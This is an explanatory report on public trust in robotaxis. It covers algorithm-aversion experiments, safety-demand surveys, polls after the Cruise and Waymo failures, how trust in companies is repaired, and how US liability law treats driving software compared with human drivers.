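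Participants correctly believed that the model, a fixed formula, could not learn from its wrong forecasts, but they overestimated how much they would learn from their own. In a study of 206 people who all had practice, participants' average error was 29.1 percentile points during the 15 practice rounds and 28.6 afterwards, so feedback taught them almost nothing. The model's error was 22.6 both times.

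Self-driving cars do not fit either description neatly. The company's engineers do the learning, out of sight of anyone who saw the failure, so a bystander who expects the same car to repeat its mistake the next morning is probably right. Whether it will repeat the mistake in three months depends on whether the company's fix works, and Waymo's school-bus and freeway fixes fell short. People also overestimate how much human drivers improve when corrected, since driving courses barely reduce their crashes.

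### Showing people a machine that improves

If people abandon machines because they think machines cannot learn, it should help to show them one that does. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 452 people in the United States. Participants imagined managing a call centre and estimated the number of calls on a given day from facts such as the day of the week and recent sales. After eight practice rounds, they made a ninth estimate for money, saw an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. The researchers told some people that the adviser was an industry expert and others that it was prediction software, but gave both groups the same advice.

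The researchers measured how far each participant's estimate moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 5,000 calls, sees an estimate of 6,000 and settles on 5,600 has given the advice a weight of 60 per cent.

| Adviser | New to the participant | Had erred in practice without improving | Had erred less and less in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry expert | 58% | 64% | 55% |
| Prediction software | 75% | 40% | 64% |

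The software lost almost half its influence when people had watched it make mistakes without improving, but kept most of it when they had watched it improve. The expert's influence changed much less. The groups were small, with 68 to 89 people each, and the gap between the expert's 64 per cent and the software's 40 per cent was only marginally significant. The evidence that visible improvement helped the software is somewhat stronger.

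The improving adviser was off by 12 per cent in the first round and by 4.5 per cent in the eighth. The steady one was off by about 5.5 per cent throughout, though it also finished at 4.5. People relied more on the improving software even though its overall record was worse. That was probably sensible, because its next estimate was likely to be the better one if the trend continued. If the public judged robotaxis this way, it would care more about whether failures were becoming rarer than about how many there had been.

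*How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven studies, mostly on more subjective tasks such as judging personality. In one, participants read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had been right 80 per cent of the time. They trusted the psychologist slightly more, at 5.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.6 for the algorithm. They also thought the psychologist much better able to learn from mistakes, at 5.8 compared with 4.5.

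In another study, 300 people chose between a psychologist's evaluation and an algorithm's, and could earn a bonus for picking the more accurate one. Among those who knew nothing about the algorithm, 27 per cent chose it. This rose to 51 per cent among those who knew it was right 80 per cent of the time, and to 66 per cent among those who read that its accuracy had improved from 60 to 80 per cent over a year. The researchers never gave the psychologist's record, so some of the gain may only show that people prefer a known record to an unknown one.

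Slower progress had a smaller effect. In a study of 800 people, an algorithm for choosing art improved from 55 to 65 per cent over about two years. This raised the average preference for it from 41 to 48, on a scale where 50 meant no preference between the algorithm and a human curator.

People may trust an algorithm more when it is described as able to learn. When Reich and colleagues offered 200 people the chance to let software judge the quality of an artwork for them, 44 per cent accepted an "algorithm" and 67 per cent accepted a "machine learning algorithm". In a study about online dating, this label and a one-line explanation raised trust as much as a record of improvement did. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) describes five paid studies with 1,167 people, in which a "learning" label increased the use of algorithms for financial and health decisions.

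These results should worry anyone who wants public trust to follow the evidence. A label is not evidence that errors have become rarer, so if it restores trust as well as a record does, a company can reassure people just as easily when its fixes fail.

Much of people's aversion to algorithms seems to start when they first see one fail. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with Berger and colleagues' results, in which the software had more influence than the expert before anyone had seen it err, though that difference could have been due to chance.

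*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports that an error soon after people start using an algorithm causes a large and lasting drop in their reliance on it, while a late error has a smaller, temporary effect. This difference disappeared when users had more control over how to apply the algorithm's predictions, but a robotaxi passenger has hardly any control.

Some of this distrust is reasonable, because a person whose first ride goes wrong has no good rides to weigh against it. The rule used earlier for a company's updates gives the expected chance of success as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2). After one bad ride, the expected chance that the next goes well is one in three. After 99 good rides and one bad one, it is 98 per cent, whether the bad ride came first or last. But if the software has improved since an early failure, that failure should count for less than a recent one, so lasting distrust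 over an early error is hard to justify.

### How safe people say the cars must be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China and concluded that respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

The researchers calculated that figure from survey ratings; no participant named it. Each participant considered either human-driven or self-driving cars and rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each level of risk, then compared the levels at which the two kinds of car were equally acceptable.

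In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. For deaths, participants' answers implied that they wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers, compared with 4.7 times in China. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

The method can turn a modest difference in attitude into a large ratio. Suppose that the share of people who accept human driving at a risk of *f* is *a* − *b* log₁₀ *f*, and that the share for self-driving cars is *c* lower at every level of risk. The two shares are equal when self-driving cars are 10^(*c*/*b*) times as safe as human drivers. For illustration, if each tenfold drop in risk raises acceptance by 20 percentage points and acceptance of self-driving cars is 13 points lower, the ratio is about 4.5. In that case, only 13 people in 100 would answer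 differently because a computer is driving, which sounds much less extreme than a demand for cars 4.5 times as safe.

The answers about absolute risk are even harder to take literally. Half of the Korean participants accepted a risk of one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but the actual rate was 8.5. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the level that half of participants accepted. People there still use the roads, so their survey answers are a poor guide to the risk they will tolerate.

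Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes would make its cars about 5.5 times as safe as its human benchmark. That exceeds the level of injury safety that participants in either country asked for, but Waymo's record is still too short to make the same comparison for deaths.

Liu and colleagues also studied why this gap exists. They asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine a ride with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, each with the safety record of an average human driver. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable. Lower trust in its driving accounted for this, and greater fear did not, which suggests that dread of an unfamiliar risk does not fully explain the gap. The students may have doubted that the car was as safe as the researchers had told them, which would not be a double standard.

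### Drivers who think they are better than average

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports a survey in which only 11 per cent of Americans said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The RAND researchers favoured allowing the cars at that level of safety, so their case for an early launch depends on people changing their minds.

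The survey had 1,745 participants, about half of whom answered the same question about a human ride-hailing driver. When both were 75 or 90 per cent safer than average, more people would ride with the human driver than in the self-driving car. All participants also estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 per cent. People who thought they drove more safely demanded more safety from the car.

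The median answer is more plausible than it seems. In the earlier example of 100 drivers, ten of whom had eleven times the risk of the others, each of the 90 safer drivers could truthfully say that crashes would halve if everyone drove like them. Shariff and colleagues therefore asked participants in a second survey, of 896 people, to rank themselves among US drivers. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of drivers, although only half of all drivers can be in the safer half.

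A driver who believes they drive better than most people has a good reason to turn down a car that is only slightly better than average. If this belief is why people demand so much of self-driving cars, correcting it should lower their demands. The researchers tested this in an experiment with 1,925 people in May 2018, when hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car. They told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves, using driving as one of the examples. Those participants ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average instead of the 73rd. They also set a lower standard for a human driver, but not for a self-driving car.

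On average, participants wanted the self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers and the human driver to be safer than 68 per cent. Overconfidence is therefore probably not why people demand so much safety from the cars, even though the two were correlated in the surveys. That correlation may arise because people who pick a high number on one slider tend to pick a high number on the next.

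A few people are more willing to ride in an unsafe self-driving car than with an unsafe human driver. In the survey of 896 people, 19 would have ridden in a self-driving car ranked at the bottom for safety, while only one would have ridden with a human driver ranked that low.

### Who gets the blame

People can lose confidence in a machine quickly but be slower to blame it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a primary and a secondary driver shared control. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

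Iyad Rahwan, who worked on both this study and the surveys of safety demands, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that he expected the public, and perhaps the courts, to blame the technology and its makers too little in such cases. He thought regulation might have to make up for this.

These results fit with algorithm aversion because blame is a judgment about who should have done better, while reliance depends on what people expect to happen next time. Someone who believes that software cannot learn may see little point in blaming it and also not want to ride with it again.

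The finding applies most directly to driver assistance, where a person must supervise. A robotaxi has no human driver to share the blame, but it may have a remote agent. If people judge remote agents as they judge drivers, most would blame the agent whose wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. They might then overlook the company's responsibility for deciding how much its cars rely on such answers.

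### From one failure to other machines

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) described failures in government work, such as allocating benefits and law enforcement, to 3,724 participants across 13 studies. Participants generalised more broadly from one AI system's failure to other AI systems than from one person's failure to other people. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans.

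Whether it is a bias to generalise from one self-driving car's error to other cars depends on how alike their systems are. Generalising is reasonable across a fleet that runs the same software, and much less reasonable for another company's cars.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain fault has a cause common to the whole industry, such as a shortage of school buses in everyone's training data, so that every company has it. Otherwise, each company has a separate 20 per cent chance of having it. Before anyone sees a failure, the chance that a given company has the fault is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24 per cent. Company A's car then fails in a way that reveals the fault.

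| Cars | Chance of the fault before | Chance of the fault after |
|---|---|---|
| Other cars with company A's software | 24% | 100% |
| Company B's cars | 24% | 37% |
| Company B's cars, if no common cause were possible | 20% | 20% |

The 37 per cent is the chance that both companies have the fault, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2², divided by the 24 per cent chance that company A has it. Some generalising across companies is therefore sound. Littlewood and Strigini's finding that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs also supports this. But treating all robotaxis as one fleet generalises much too far.

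People should generalise more from AI failures than from human ones, because different government agencies may have bought the same program, but no two officials have the same brain. The results of Longoni and colleagues do not show how much, if at all, the public overgeneralises from AI failures.

People can also generalise too far from one skill to another. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes research in which people assumed that the same tasks are hard for AI as for people, and so concluded too much from its failures on tasks people find easy and its successes on tasks they find hard.

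Someone who drove between traffic cones into a group of construction vehicles would seem a bad driver in general, because people's driving skills tend to go together. Waymo's cars have made that error repeatedly, yet they have far fewer injury crashes at intersections than average drivers. This error, which looks stupid to a person, is good evidence about how the software handles closed lanes but weak evidence about how it handles anything else.

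### An experiment to separate bias from sound inference

Most of these studies asked people what they would trust, accept or choose. The answers mix a prediction about the machine with a preference for or against it. To separate the two, researchers need to ask for predictions in a setting where they know the right answer.

Researchers could run two planners, such as those in the *ContinualDrive* experiment, through several hundred simulated scenes, and have a few hundred people drive the same scenes in a simulator. This would show how often a planner that fails in one scene fails in a similar one, and how often the other planner fails there too. It would also give the same two figures for people.

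Each participant would watch one failure and learn whether software or a person was driving. They would then estimate the chance that a driver fails in a similar scene, and earn money for accuracy. Half would judge the same driver and half a different one, which makes four groups. If estimates typically vary by about 25 percentage points from person to person, the experiment would need roughly 200 people in each group to reliably detect a ten-point difference between how far participants generalise from one software driver to another and from one human driver to another.

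If participants generalise soundly, their estimates will be close to the measured rates, and they will expect more failures from the same planner than from a different one. If they are biased, they will expect the second planner to share the first one's failures far more often than it does, but they will not make a similar mistake about people. The researchers could tell some participants that the two planners came from different developers. If that alone corrected their estimates, the cause would be that they did not know how the industry works, and companies and journalists could remedy that.

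A second round could test the belief about learning. The researchers would retrain the planners on their failures, give the human drivers feedback on theirs, and ask participants to predict how much each had improved. Participants would then choose whether to ride with the software or a person. Some might correctly predict that the software would fail less often and still choose the person. Better crash statistics probably wouldn't change their minds, because their predictions would already be right.

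## What failures and repairs have done to public trust

Most people know self-driving cars only from the news. When they hear that one has driven past a stopped school bus, few can compare the report with their own experience as passengers, and even fewer can tell whether a later repair worked.

Several surveys in 2026 asked Americans how they felt about self-driving cars. Bishop (2026) described a Pew Research Center survey in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, and Batur and Pendyala (2026) reported a larger one from the University of Texas in *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*. The market research firms JD Power and YouGov published *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) and *Driverless Cars* (2026), respectively. The University of Southern California's LABarometer survey covered Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates.

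| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February, 5,119 US adults | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 23% at least somewhat comfortable, 71% not too or not at all |
| Batur and Pendyala | February–March, 8,567 US adults | Comfort riding alone in one | 25% comfortable |
| LABarometer | 20 February–10 May, 1,280 county residents | Safety from accidents in one | 9% "safe" or "very safe" |
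| JD Power | April, 2,898 US vehicle owners | Comfort riding in one | Fewer than 25% comfortable |
| YouGov | 1–5 May, 1,112 US adult citizens | "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?" | 7% a driverless car, 65% a car driven by an average person |

In each survey, about a quarter of Americans said they would be comfortable in a self-driving car. The YouGov answers are harder to reconcile with Waymo's crash record, though YouGov asked about driverless cars in general.

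YouGov also asked whether driverless cars were safer than five years ago. About 38 per cent thought so and 22 per cent thought they were less safe. Many people accept the makers' claim that the cars are improving but would still rather ride with a human driver today.

### Fear before and after the best-known failures

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* (2024) and InsideEVs have reported the results.

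| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Best-known robotaxi or test-car failure since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber test car killed a pedestrian, March 2018 |
| Early 2022 | 55% | None as well known |
| Early 2023 | 68% | None as well known |
| Early 2024 | 66% | Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, October 2023 |
| Early 2025 | 61% | None as well known |

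Fear rose after the Uber death, but four years later it was lower than before it. The largest rise, 13 points, came in the year before the Cruise crash, and the survey after that crash found slightly less fear. AAA attributed the high level of fear in 2024 to well-publicised incidents, but a single crash does not explain these changes. Some of the rise in 2023 may have come from news about driver assistance. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reported that 22 per cent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision, so crashes involving those systems may well have made people more afraid of robotaxis.

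Trust has recovered only a little. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, 13 per cent of 888 people sampled in 2025 would trust a self-driving car, up from 9 per cent a year earlier but below the 15 per cent of 2022. The margin of error was 4.4 points, so the small changes since 2023 could be mostly chance.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found a longer decline, using about 2,000 responses collected each summer. Drivers' trust that fully self-driving cars would reduce crashes fell, as did their comfort with self-driving taxis. Their trust in driver assistance and their comfort with self-driving trains rose, so a general dislike of automation cannot be the reason. In 2025, 81 per cent were extremely or very concerned about a malfunction in a car that drives itself everywhere. The Foundation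 suggested that coverage of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes had shaped these views, but it did not test the idea.

Enthusiasm has risen recently. YouGov found 26 per cent of Americans enthusiastic about driverless cars in March 2025, 25 per cent in September 2025 and 32 per cent in May 2026. The rise to 32 per cent is larger than chance would normally produce, and it came during the months of Waymo's school-bus recall and the San Francisco blackout. JD Power's confidence index was 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026. Together, the polls suggest that individual failures affect national opinion less than the companies or their critics tend to assume.

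### People who have ridden in one

In the Pew survey, 5 per cent of adults had ridden in a driverless car. Of those, 40 per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not.

Much of that gap must come from who chooses to ride. Batur and Pendyala found that men, younger adults and people with graduate degrees were more likely to have ridden, and the same groups were more comfortable with the cars. But selection may not explain all of it. If riding changed nobody's mind, the Pew figures would mean that about 30 per cent of very comfortable Americans had already taken a ride, yet only 19 per cent of people in the YouGov survey thought driverless taxis were available in their own town. Enthusiasts may be concentrated in those towns or have ridden while travelling, so this is only weak evidence that riding itself reassures people.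 A company could test this by offering free rides by lottery and later surveying both winners and losers.

If riding does reassure people, a software fix can restore trust more easily among riders than among everyone else, because riders can notice that a car now handles a junction where it used to get stuck, while people who have only seen the video of the failure cannot.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light, and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet, according to Local News Matters (2024). Cruise said the car had classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact, so the error was in how the car classified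 the crash.

A human driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise considered the second unavoidable. But the company's early explanations to the public and regulators focused on the human driver and left out the dragging (OPB, *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024). In meetings with regulators, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging but did not point it out, and bad internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service in every city. Its chief executive and other senior managers left.

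The software repair took about five weeks. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars, its whole driverless fleet, and updated them so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. The company estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise also tried to repair its reputation. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose January 2024 report blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Cruise accepted the findings and apologised for "breaching the trust of our regulators, the media, and the public", as ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short'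 in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reported. General Motors, Cruise's owner, hoped the admission would help get the cars back on the road, according to Welch's *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (2024).

The penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. California's utilities commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. It admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission gave people who had been reassured by the lawyers' conclusion in January reason to doubt it.

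Cruise had resumed testing in Arizona by then, but it never restored its driverless service. In December 2024 General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

### Why the software fix did not save Cruise

General Motors' decision was about money as well as trust, so it is not a clear measure of either. Cruise had no income from driverless rides for more than a year while Waymo was expanding. AAA's survey a few months after the crash suggests that it did not make Americans in general more afraid of self-driving cars. Cruise first lost the trust of the officials who controlled its permits, and it could not sell driverless rides without those permits.

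The November update corrected what Cruise's cars do after a collision, but it could not resolve the officials' main complaint, which was about what Cruise's employees had told them.

Cruise could not show that the update worked. It estimated that the failure was very rare, so it would have needed at least 30 million miles without a recurrence to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was below one in 10 million miles. That was far more than its cars had driven without a driver. Simulation and track tests could provide some evidence, but outsiders would have had to rely on Cruise's account of the results.

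Distrust makes a company's announcement that a fix worked less convincing. Suppose 70 per cent of fixes of a certain kind work, and an honest company announces success for 95 per cent of the fixes that work and 20 per cent of those that don't. Its announcement raises an outsider's confidence in the fix from 70 to 92 per cent. For a company that would announce success regardless, confidence stays at 70 per cent. If the outsider thinks the two kinds of company are equally likely, confidence rises only to 79 per cent. An honest engineer at a distrusted company therefore has trouble getting credit even for a fix that works.

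### Experiments on repairing trust

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed people a job interview in which an applicant for an accounting post faced an accusation about a past tax return. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was of incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was of dishonesty. A likely reason is that people think competence can improve, but take one dishonest act as a sign of character. Denial is risky for a robotaxi company, though, because the car's log may later disprove it.

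Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, had participants play repeated rounds of a game for money with a partner who let them down. Trust recovered after consistent good behaviour, and faster if the partner promised to change. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and the same good behaviour. Cruise's history is close to the case with deception, except that Cruise never established a consistent record of good behaviour afterwards.

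How well a machine's apology works seems to depend on timing. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. An apology, a promise or an extra reason to trust the robot could each restore trust if it came when the robot next asked people to follow it, but not straight after the mistake. If robotaxis are similar, a statement on the day of a crash may restore less trust than the same information shown to someone about to book a ride.

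Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, found that people who learned why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when that was unwarranted. A company that explains a failure clearly may regain trust before it has fixed anything, much as the label "machine learning" restored trust in the experiments on algorithm aversion.

Apologies, denials, explanations and promises all do less to repair trust when failures repeat. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that kept making mistakes and responded to each with one of the four. None fully restored its trustworthiness, and denials did worst. The result fits what happened in Austin, though the tasks were low-stakes and the participants dealt with the robot directly, whereas most people who distrust robotaxis have never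 used one.

### Waymo's riders and its critics

Travis Pickford, the school police official who later compared Waymo with ticketed drivers, told The Texas Tribune that the company at first rejected the Austin school district's view that its cars endangered students. He said Waymo must have known about the violations because it paid every ticket on time. Waymo then told the district in writing that its updates were in place, but more violations followed. "The Waymos were not learning, and that was concerning to us," Pickford said. In the experiments' terms, this was a failure of competence followed by a denial and then a broken promise.

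On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in downtown Austin. A police officer moved the car within two minutes, and officials said the delay had not significantly affected the response. A video of the incident still spread widely, with an onlooker saying that this was why there should be no self-driving cars. Austin had logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, but the city could not restrict them because Texas took that power away from cities in 2017.

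Many Americans want their communities to have more control. In the YouGov survey, 51 per cent opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own town and 31 per cent supported it. About three in four respondents to Batur and Pendyala's survey thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. In September 2026, Newsweek reported a crackdown on Waymo in San Diego.

Meanwhile, ridership grew. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Weekly rides had fallen from about 315,000 in June to 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. Hubbard linked the dip to the freeway pause and said freeway rides resumed at the end of July. Riders came back within weeks of that, which suggests that the dip was due more to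 the reduced service than to a loss of trust.

Ridership is a good measure of trust only among riders. Even if each ride in a September week had carried a different Californian, those riders would have made up less than 1 per cent of the state's population. Rides can therefore grow by half while most people's opinions stay the same or get worse. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), for example, reports that Americans' impression of the brand declined over 2026 while more of them considered using it.

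People also choose self-driving cars for reasons unrelated to crashes. In Los Angeles County, 23 per cent of residents rated self-driving cars safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17 per cent for Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21 and 13 per cent. A woman may therefore prefer to take a Waymo home at night even if she thinks a human would drive more safely.

The ridership figures end on 30 September, the day before the first of the freeway incidents that led to the November recall, and the surveys are even older, so neither shows how the public reacted to the autumn recalls. The next quarter's ridership will also be hard to interpret, because California's freeway ban makes the service less useful even to people who trust it completely. Ridership on routes that never used a freeway would be a better measure of trust.

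Paoletto reported that Waymo will have to prove to California's regulators that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return to the state's freeways. The freeway ban is much milder than the sanction Cruise faced. Waymo kept its permits for other streets, and the regulators objected to how its cars drove but did not accuse the company of hiding anything.

### Trust in the car, the company and the regulator

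Trusting a car means expecting it to drive safely, so a software fix can restore trust if it works and people can see that it does. People can see this most easily when the failure was common. Riders would soon notice if cars stopped getting stuck at dark junctions, and the Austin district's cameras would show whether they had stopped passing buses. Hardly anyone could see whether a fix had worked for a failure as rare as Cruise's.

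Trusting the company means believing what it reports about its failures and repairs. Each fix that works builds a little of that trust, provided the company described the fix accurately beforehand. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That claim would do more for its reputation if it also published its failure rate per stopped bus. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works with JD Power on its index, thinks engineering progress and public education are not enough. He called for "transparent performance data, governance guardrails and clear accountability".

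Trust in the regulator is the hardest to measure, because these polls cover rules but not the agencies that enforce them. In the YouGov survey, 71 per cent of people wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6 per cent wanted less. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reported that Texans liked the idea of the cars but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. These results could mean that people trust regulators to oversee the cars, or that they think regulators have so far done it badly.

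A software fix cannot restore confidence in a regulator, and a failed fix can damage that confidence if the regulator had accepted the company's word. After the Cruise crash, an agency that relied on Cruise's account suspended the company's permits only once another agency had supplied the missing part of that account. Regulators who obtain the logs and count the failures themselves can vouch for a repair even when nobody believes the company.

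## What regulators and courts require of machine drivers and human drivers

Claims Journal reported that a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, and that NHTSA opened an investigation. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries. Waymo calculated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

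A court judges a human driver's conduct, but it would probably treat a case about driving software as a product claim. The two tests can lead to different results.

### One crash under two tests

A driver is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would in the same situation. If a driver going 17 mph past a school and double-parked cars braked but hit a child at 14 mph, the child's family would point out that any driver could have seen the school and the parked cars, and argue that a careful person would have been going slower. If the jury thought 17 mph was reasonable and the driver had braked as quickly as most people can, the driver would probably not be liable. Neither a clean record nor inexperience would excuse a careless driver.

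US law recognises three kinds of product defect. These are manufacturing defects, where a product departs from the maker's own design (a cracked casting, for example), defective designs, and inadequate warnings. To prove a design defect, an injured person does not have to show that any engineer was careless, but in most states they do have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In California, they only have to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

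The family could propose a plausible alternative design, in which the software keeps to 15 mph beside double-parked cars outside schools. This might have prevented the injury while adding a few seconds per trip. During steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with each metre. Here it fell by at least 17² − 6², or 253, whose square root is 15.9. With the same braking over the same distance, a car travelling at 15.9 mph or less would have stopped before reaching the child.

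The test for a defective design compares the car with a better car. This can be stricter than comparing a driver with a reasonable person, partly because engineers can replay the crash with different software. Waymo could therefore lose a case that a human driver would win, even though its car hit the child at less than half the human driver's speed.

If Waymo then lowered its speeds near schools, the family might want to show the update to the jury. Federal courts do not accept a later safety improvement as proof of negligence or a defect, because doing so might discourage makers from improving their products. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule does not cover strict product liability claims. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous and risk more lawsuits just to keep one improvement out of evidence.

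The product test can also be easier on companies in practice, because expert analysis of driving software may cost more than a minor injury claim is worth, while a witness may be enough to prove that a person drove carelessly. Koopman and Widen have proposed holding the company responsible whenever its car drives in a way that would be negligent for a human driver, which would spare victims most of that expense.

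Courts sometimes judge both the driver's conduct and the product's design and warnings in a single crash. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had reached for a dropped phone. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver for his negligence and one-third to Tesla for its design and warnings.

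Rustad (2023), in *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars*, proposed holding companies that supply software for these cars strictly liable for dangerously defective code. He objected to software makers using licence agreements to disclaim warranties and cap damages. His proposal would change little for Waymo, which supplies the software and runs the cars, and whose contracts do not bind pedestrians. It would matter more if a carmaker bought its driving software from another firm.

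### Judging the fleet as one driver

In 2017, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued that courts could evaluate self-driving software by the performance of its whole fleet, and should not judge it by the details of a single crash. He reasoned that a fleet in effect has one driver, because the same operating system decides how every car drives. According to NYU Law's summary of his argument, a manufacturer may avoid liability if fleet data show that its cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones.

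Under Geistfeld's conditions, the data would have to come from testing before the cars went on sale, the system would have to be fully working when it crashed, and the maker would have to warn customers about the remaining risk.

A fleet's record deserves more weight than a person's because it covers many more miles. At Waymo's estimate of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about two in a lifetime of 500,000 miles, too few to tell a careful driver from a careless one. Waymo's record covers hundreds of millions of miles, and the company reports 93 per cent fewer injured pedestrians than average drivers would cause. If its testing before launch had shown a similar advantage, the Santa Monica family would probably lose under Geistfeld's test.

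Suppose a fleet has 40 injury crashes over a distance in which average drivers would have 100. The fleet's cars helped cause 20 of its 40 crashes. A feasible better design would have prevented 15 of those 20, and a careful human driver would have avoided 10 of those 15.

| Test | Crashes for which the company pays |
|---|---|
| Would a careful person have avoided it? | 10 |
| Would a feasible better design have prevented it? | 15 |
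| Did the car help cause it? | 20 |
| Is the fleet at least twice as safe as people? | 0, unless the system malfunctioned |

Geistfeld's test makes liability predictable, which could bring safe cars to the market sooner. If the fleet would otherwise have stayed off the road, its launch prevents 60 crashes. But once a fleet has passed the test, the company saves nothing in damages by removing a known fault, even one that is cheap to fix. This is an odd result if the main advantage of machines is that companies can fix them.

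The test also depends on what counts as a fully working system. Waymo recalled its software as defective after its cars drove on too early past stopped school buses, even though the software was running as its engineers had built it. After an update, the testing data may also describe software that the car no longer runs. Fleet data seem better suited to deciding whether to allow the cars at all than whether to compensate an injured child.

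### When bad driving is a defect

A person who drives past a stopped school bus breaks state traffic law, and the car's maker is not involved. When software does it, the manoeuvre is part of the vehicle's performance, and the federal vehicle safety law of 1966 covers performance defects that create an unreasonable risk of accidents. NHTSA announced in 2016 that its authority over defects extends to automated technology and software. A maker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and repair the vehicles for free.

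The unreasonable-risk test for vehicle defects is stricter than the law for people because it does not require a comparison with human drivers. Waymo could not have avoided its school-bus recall just by showing that people pass stopped school buses more often. Companies must also report many crashes to NHTSA if automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, a duty that no human driver has.

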